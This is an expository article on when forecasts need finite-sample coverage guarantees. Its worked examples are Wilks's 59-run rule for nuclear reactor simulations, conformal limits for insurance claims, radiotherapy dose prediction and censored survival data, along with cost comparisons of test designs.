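Manokhin's benchmark includes an extreme case of clustered misses. It covers 380 forecast windows, each 24 or 30 steps long, from six data sets. DeepNPTS, a neural network that learns how to sample from past values, had average coverage of 66% at a nominal level of 95%. In about a tenth of the windows, its intervals missed the outcome at every or nearly every step. If each step had an independent 34% chance of a miss, 24 misses in a row would happen less than once in a hundred billion windows.

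The simpler method NPTS, which samples past values with more weight on recent ones, had coverage of exactly 95% but the worst average accuracy rank of the six methods compared. Manokhin's own method had coverage of 89%. The article also describes it as reaching 95% on every data set, which cannot be right if the average is 89%.

Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, compared eight kinds of nominal 90% interval on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, forecasting 12 months ahead with the same type of model throughout. Five reached 90% coverage on average, including the model's standard intervals, which assume normal errors. The three that fell short were all versions of conformal prediction adapted to time series, so a method's name is a poor guide to its coverage in practice. Split conformal prediction with a separate calibration for each horizon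 reached 90% and had the best combined score for width and misses.

Looking at each series separately would reveal more than the average does, but 12 outcomes per series are very few. Even if every interval had an independent 90% chance of containing its outcome, about 11% of the series, or some 330 out of 3,000, would have realized coverage of 75% or less. Their records would look just like those of series whose intervals are too narrow.

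## Which forecasting settings need a guarantee at every sample size

Forecasters who have no long record to check coverage against must rely on a theorem or a model. Whether they need a theorem that holds at every sample size depends on how many relevant cases they have, how much they know about the distribution and how serious a miss would be. The answer differs across nuclear licensing, insurance and medicine.

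### Fifty-nine runs of a reactor code

If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor, emergency cooling must keep the metal tubes around the fuel below a set temperature. Engineers have no collection of past accidents from which to forecast that temperature, so they simulate the accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says in a regulatory guide that they must account for uncertainty in the simulation so that there is a "high probability" of staying within the limits.

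Engineers usually take this to mean the 95/95 criterion. They must show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of simulated outcomes would lie below the limit, which makes the result a one-sided tolerance limit. They run the code n times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and compare the highest temperature with the limit. As in the earlier calculation for tolerance regions, the highest of n runs falls short of the true 95th percentile with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the criterion requires

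1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

With 58 runs the confidence is 94.9%, and with 59 it is 95.2%. The rule follows from Wilks's work on ranks, and the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to the field in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, an article from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the rule's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with established regulation. The number 59 does not depend on the shape of the output's distribution or on how many inputs are uncertain.

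Mui and Kozlowski (2017), in *Confirmation of Wilks’ Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling*, tested the rule on a reactor code with 31 uncertain inputs. They ran the code 1,000 times for each of two input distributions, then repeatedly drew 59 results at random. The highest of the 59 exceeded the 95th percentile of the full set in 949 of 1,000 trials for one distribution and 948 for the other. The formula predicts about 952, and chance could easily explain the difference.

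The rule tends to set a high limit. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it at Idaho National Laboratory on a standard normal distribution. The highest of 59 values averaged 2.313, which is 41% above the true 95th percentile of 1.645. The percentage would be smaller for a temperature whose mean is well above zero. Mui and Kozlowski found a mean of 961 °C and a standard deviation of 59 °C with normally distributed inputs. For a normal distribution with those values, the limit would average about 1,097 °C against a true percentile of 1,058 °C, an overshoot of under 4%.

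Roughly half of the 41% overshoot comes from requiring 95% confidence. Even an engineer who knew that the output was normal, and so used the average plus 2.02 sample standard deviations as a 95/95 limit from 59 runs, would overshoot by about 22%. More runs also reduce the overshoot. Hallee and Metzroth recommend using the fourth-highest of 153 results, which meets the same criterion and overshoots by 21%.

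In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2005) object that repeating the calculation often gives a higher limit. They drew 58 values from a skewed distribution and found a maximum of about 45. In 1,000 further sets of 58, the maximum was higher 224 times. Their general formula implies that the maximum of a single repeat exceeds the original maximum half the time, since the two sets are equally likely to contain the higher value. They conclude that the method needs a larger safety margin.

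However, the rule is designed to give a limit above the 95th percentile, not to bound the results of later runs. The 95th percentile in their example was 27.7, and 949 of the 1,000 further maxima were above it. The objection is stronger against the choice of 95%. If 1% of simulated accidents exceed the safety limit, there is a 55% chance that 59 runs will include none of them. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) gives an example with 2,500 possible states, a few of which violate the limit. In 45 of 100 trials of 90 random runs each, no run violated the limit.

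Repeating the set of runs threatens the guarantee if the engineer can choose which set to report. The lower of two independent maxima exceeds the 95th percentile with probability only 0.952², or about 90.5%. A regulator must therefore require the applicant to fix the number of runs in advance and report them all.

Pál and Makai propose counting how many runs exceed the safety limit instead. With exact binomial probabilities, this is equivalent to Wilks's rule, since the maximum is below the limit exactly when no run exceeds it. The 95/95 criterion allows no violations in 59 runs, one in 93 and two in 124. But for more than 50 runs they recommend a normal approximation, and their table accepts two violations in 110 runs. The exact confidence there is 91.7%, so the asymptotic formula falls short of the 95% that Wilks's rule guarantees.

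The guarantee is exact here because a random number generator makes the runs independent, but it applies to the code's output, not to the reactor. When Mui and Kozlowski simulated a cooling experiment, their average peak temperature was about 70 °C above the measured one. An overestimate is the safer error, but the 59 runs would not reveal an underestimate. The result also depends on the input distributions, and changing them from uniform to normal raised the 95th percentile from 1,054 to 1,065 °C.

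### A single claim and an insurer's capital

Hong simulated upper limits for insurance claims at the 99.5% level, with 200 past claims in each of 2,000 samples. One method was conformal. Another was a gamma regression, which assumes that claims follow a gamma distribution, and the third was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Their coverage was as follows:

| Simulated claims | Conformal | Gamma regression | Random forest |
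|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma distribution, one feature | 99.50% | 99.75% | 98.10% |
| Heavy right tail, one feature | 99.60% | 57.80% | 98.80% |
| Heavy right tail, three features | 99.65% | 70.20% | 98.80% |

The gamma regression did well when its assumption was right and very badly otherwise. The random forest missed two to four times as often as it should have. Hong set the forest's width from errors on the training data, which tend to be too small. The conformal result follows from the rank argument. With 200 past claims, the limit is the largest claim after a small adjustment for the features, and its coverage is 200/201, or 99.50%.

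The figure of 57.8% probably overstates the danger of a wrong model. In that simulation the claim almost equaled the feature, so a sensible regression would have given high limits when the feature was high. But the regression's limits had a median of 3.28 and a 90th percentile of only 3.90, while the feature's 90th percentile was 11.5. A fixed limit of 3.28 would have had about 57% coverage, so the fitted limits evidently made little use of the feature. The conformal limit also made little use of it, because its adjustment is only 1/200 of the difference between the new feature and an old one.

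In Hong's 2026 article, the limits had a nominal level of 90% and used 50 past claims. In the two simulations not described earlier, coverage was between 90% and 92%, and average length was 0.75 to 1.87 times that of the best fixed interval.

Hong links the 99.5% level to Solvency II, the European Union's rules on insurers' capital. From 22,036 settled injury claims, the conformal method gives an upper limit of 544,093 for the next claim, and Hong writes that an insurer could comply by setting its risk capital for this line of business at that amount. This confuses a limit on one claim with the Solvency II requirement, which concerns the loss of an insurer's own funds over one year and so depends on all its claims together, its investments and its other risks.

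The average claim in these data is 38,367, so the proposed capital would pay for about 14 average claims. An insurer with 1,000 independent claims a year would expect five of them to exceed the limit, and the chance that none did would be 0.7%.

A distribution-free limit on the right quantity, the insurer's annual loss, would have to treat each year as one case. At the 99.5% level, a finite limit requires at least 199 exchangeable years. With 30 years of data, using the largest annual loss as the limit gives coverage of 30/31, or 96.8%, and even that assumes that the insurer's business and the economy did not change over those years. Although the stakes are high and a regulator wants assurance, the data cannot support a distribution-free guarantee at the 99.5% level, so insurers have to extrapolate with a model or a standard formula.

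### Radiation doses and unfinished lifetimes

Before radiotherapy, planners decide how much radiation each part of the body should receive. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, forecast these doses by averaging the predictions of 16 neural networks, and put prediction intervals around the forecasts. They held out 100 of their 340 patients with head and neck cancer. They split these 100 at random into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing, and repeated the split 25 times.

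A dose map consists of many small cubes called voxels. Errors in neighbouring voxels of one patient are related, so Brodeur and colleagues gave each patient a single score and ranked patients by it. With the largest voxel error as the score, a 90% region should contain the true dose in every voxel for at least 90% of patients. Its coverage was 91%, but the median interval was 44 to 56 gray wide, depending on the part of the body, on a scale of 0 to 80. With a less demanding score that excluded the worst tenth of each patient's voxels, the intervals covered at least 90% of the voxels for 90% of test patients, and the median width was about 18 gray. Calibrating each type of anatomical region separately reduced this to 8.6 gray in the tumour targets.

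The coverage figures are little guide to coverage for future patients. Randomly splitting a fixed group of 100 makes the calibration and test patients exchangeable, so the average coverage had to be near 46/51, or 90.2%, regardless of how good the neural networks were. A hospital that treats different patients or plans differently would need its own calibration cases. The interval widths are more informative, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they may limit clinical use. The intervals are wide partly because several plans can be acceptable. One plan may spare the left salivary gland and another the right, so the interval for each gland has to include both high and low doses. The region then also contains a plan that gives a high dose to both glands.

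Survival forecasts face another difficulty because many lifetimes in the data are censored, meaning observation ended before death. Bladt (2026), in *Conformal prediction regions for multivariate and censored lifetimes*, sets lower limits on how long both members of an insured couple will live. Bladt calibrates the method only on contracts observed for a minimum period, such as five years. These contracts are not typical of the whole portfolio. In Canadian annuity data, the share observed for five years was 50% when the man was under 65 at entry and 83% when he was 75 to 80. Bladt therefore weights each contract by the inverse of the probability that a couple of those ages would be observed for long enough.

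If these probabilities are known, the guarantee holds at every sample size. It also holds with equal weights if the length of observation is unrelated to both the couple's ages and their lifetimes. But if the insurer has to estimate the probabilities, as in the Canadian data, the guarantee holds only in the limit.

*Conformal prediction for censored life history data* simulated 90% prediction regions for the days a patient would spend alive and the days spent alive outside hospital, using 400 calibration patients. When the model for censoring left out a risk factor, weighting alone gave coverage of 78.4%. Adding a correct model of patients' histories raised coverage to 91.1%. When both models left out the risk factor, coverage was 72.7%.

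The paper's finite-sample bound is weak with 400 calibration patients. If every patient has at least a 50% chance of remaining under observation for the full period and one of the two models is perfect, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 53%. Reducing the sampling error in the bound to one percentage point would take about 550,000 patients.

A researcher planning a study can sometimes avoid this problem by following every patient for the full period. The ordinary rank argument then applies without weights.

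### When the stronger guarantee is worth its price

These examples suggest that a forecaster needs finite-sample validity when the distribution is unknown and there are too few past cases for the coverage level sought. Both conditions are necessary, because an ordinary percentile is accurate when there are many cases, and a method such as the t interval can be exact at small n when the family of distributions is known.

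What counts as few depends on the level. When n(1 − α) is a whole number, using the ordinary percentile of n past values as an upper limit raises the miss rate above α by a proportion of

(1 − α)/(α(n + 1)),

for independent draws from a continuous distribution. This is roughly one divided by nα, the number of past values expected to exceed the true limit. With 200 claims at the 99.5% level, only one claim should exceed it, and the ordinary percentile misses almost twice as often as it should. With 200 claims at the 90% level, twenty should exceed it, and the miss rate is only 4.5% too high.

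The distribution of errors is harder to know when the forecaster is opaque. An engineer may have physical reasons to expect normal measurement errors, but nobody has comparable reasons to expect a particular distribution for the errors of 16 neural networks. Ranking the errors removes the need to know their distribution, at least for average coverage.

How much extra width is justified depends on how much harm a miss would do. A retailer whose 90% limits have 87% coverage will run out of stock a little more often, will notice, and can adjust. An error of the same size in a reactor's safety margin may never be detected, because nobody wants to let enough failures happen to reveal it.

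A guarantee is also more valuable when the forecaster must certify the level to someone else. A licence applicant benefits from a favourable result, so the regulator has reason to distrust a distribution the applicant chose. The regulator can check 59 runs and their maximum without deciding whether that distribution is right, although the code and its inputs still need review.

All these conditions concern the need for the guarantee. Whether it is available depends on having enough cases that are close to exchangeable with the next one:

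| Forecast | Level | Cases available | Minimum for a finite limit | Is the guarantee available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a reactor code | 95%, with 95% confidence | As many runs as the engineer pays for | 59 | Yes, for the code |
| One insurance claim | 99.5% | 22,036 | 199 | Yes, if claims are exchangeable |
| An insurer's loss in a year | 99.5% | Perhaps 30 years | 199 | No |
| A patient's dose map | 90% | 50 | 9 | Yes, but with wide intervals |
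| Lifetimes with estimated censoring weights | 90% | Hundreds or thousands | Depends on the weights | Only approximately |

### Where an asymptotic method is enough

Finite-sample and asymptotic methods give nearly the same answer when the record is long and stable. Hong's 2026 article includes real data on 1,340 car injury claims. For the first 1,339, the finite-sample 90% limit that ignores the features is $8,090 and the ordinary 90th percentile is $8,080, a difference too small to matter for any decision. At the 95% level the two limits are $16,300 and $15,510, a larger gap because claims are sparser there. If claims grow over time, the resulting error would be the same for both methods and could easily be larger than either gap.

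A well-tested model can outperform a distribution-free method, especially for individual cases. In one of Bladt's simulations, with 2,000 couples, a correctly specified survival model averaged 89.9% coverage and the conformal method averaged 90.4%. The model's coverage varied about half as much between data sets (a standard deviation of 0.6 points against 1.1). For couples of given ages, its coverage differed from 90% by an average of 0.5 points, against 1.3 for the conformal method. An insurer with strong evidence for the model would lose precision by ignoring it.

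Only a model can also give a finite limit when the level is too high for the data alone to support one. The insurer with 30 annual losses needs a model at the 99.5% level. The guarantee then depends on how accurately the model describes the tail, which 30 years of data can hardly test.

Some forecasters need intervals that are accurate for a particular case more than they need coverage that is exact on average. In the Canadian data on 12,357 couples, Bladt's nominal 90% limits held for 91.4% of the couples observed for five years. They held for 87.4% of those in which the man was 80 or older at entry, and 86.0% of those in which the woman was. Calibrating within age bands raised these figures to 91.0% and 91.5% but shortened the guaranteed lifetimes. To get accurate limits at each exact age, the insurer has to assume that survival changes smoothly with age and accept a result that holds only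 as the sample size goes to infinity.

The need for a guarantee also depends on how the interval is used. In Hong's first simulation, the random forest's intervals were less than a third as long as the conformal ones on average, and they missed 1.9% of claims instead of 0.5%. A claims department picking out unusual cases for review might reasonably prefer the shorter intervals, but certifying them as 99.5% limits would be wrong.

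### When past cases do not resemble the next one

Neither guarantee helps after a change of regime. Suppose claims are exponentially distributed and a court ruling raises every future claim by 20%. A limit with 90% coverage before the ruling then has 85.3% coverage. Coverage of a 99.5% limit falls to 98.8%, so claims exceed it 2.4 times as often. Collecting more claims from before the ruling does not change these figures. Adaptive methods can raise the limits once new claims arrive, but the insurer has to set the first limits after the ruling by judging its effect.

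For a one-off event such as the first flight of a new type of rocket, an insurer has no earlier flights of that rocket to use, so a distribution-free region for its cost would include every possible value. The insurer could use the first flights of other rockets, but would have to decide which of them are comparable. Neither theorem helps with that decision, and a different choice can give a very different forecast.

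Engineers lack comparable reactor accidents to study, so they simulate them. They can generate as many exchangeable cases as they have the computing time to run, but the uncertainty is then about how well the code and its input distributions represent a real accident.

### How many runs to buy

Suppose an engineer has to show that a fuel design meets the 95/95 criterion with a limit of 1,100 °C. The code's output is normally distributed with a mean of 961 °C and a standard deviation of 59 °C, but the engineer does not know this. The true 95th percentile is 1,058 °C, so the design should pass. The engineer can choose between several tests, and a good test should rarely pass a design whose 95th percentile is exactly at the limit.

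| Compare with 1,100 °C | Runs | Chance that this design passes | Chance that a borderline design passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 95th percentile (third-highest result) | 59 | 98% | 43% |
| Highest result | 59 | 58% | 4.8% |
| Second-highest result | 93 | 79% | 5.0% |
| Third-highest result | 124 | 89% | 5.0% |
| Fourth-highest result | 153 | 95% | 4.9% |
| Average + 2.02 standard deviations | 59 | about 93% | 5%, if the output is normal |

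The ordinary percentile converges to the true percentile as the number of runs grows, but a test based on it with 59 runs passes a borderline design 43% of the time, so a regulator who wants 95% confidence should not accept it. A test based on the highest of 59 results meets that criterion, but it can fail a sound design 42% of the time.

If each run costs $2,000 and failing the test delays the licence at a cost of $1 million, the expected total cost is about $540,000 for the highest of 59 results, $398,000 for the second-highest of 93, $356,000 for the third-highest of 124 and $360,000 for the fourth-highest of 153. The minimum of 59 runs has the highest expected total of the four, even though it costs the least to compute, and 124 runs have the lowest by a small margin.

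The normal method would cost about $185,000, so avoiding the assumption of normality costs the engineer about $170,000. If the output were exponential, the normal method's confidence would be below 50%. The engineer could save the $170,000 by convincing the regulator that the output is close to normal, for example with thousands of earlier runs of the same code on similar designs. Without that evidence, the engineer should commit to the 124 runs before seeing any results.
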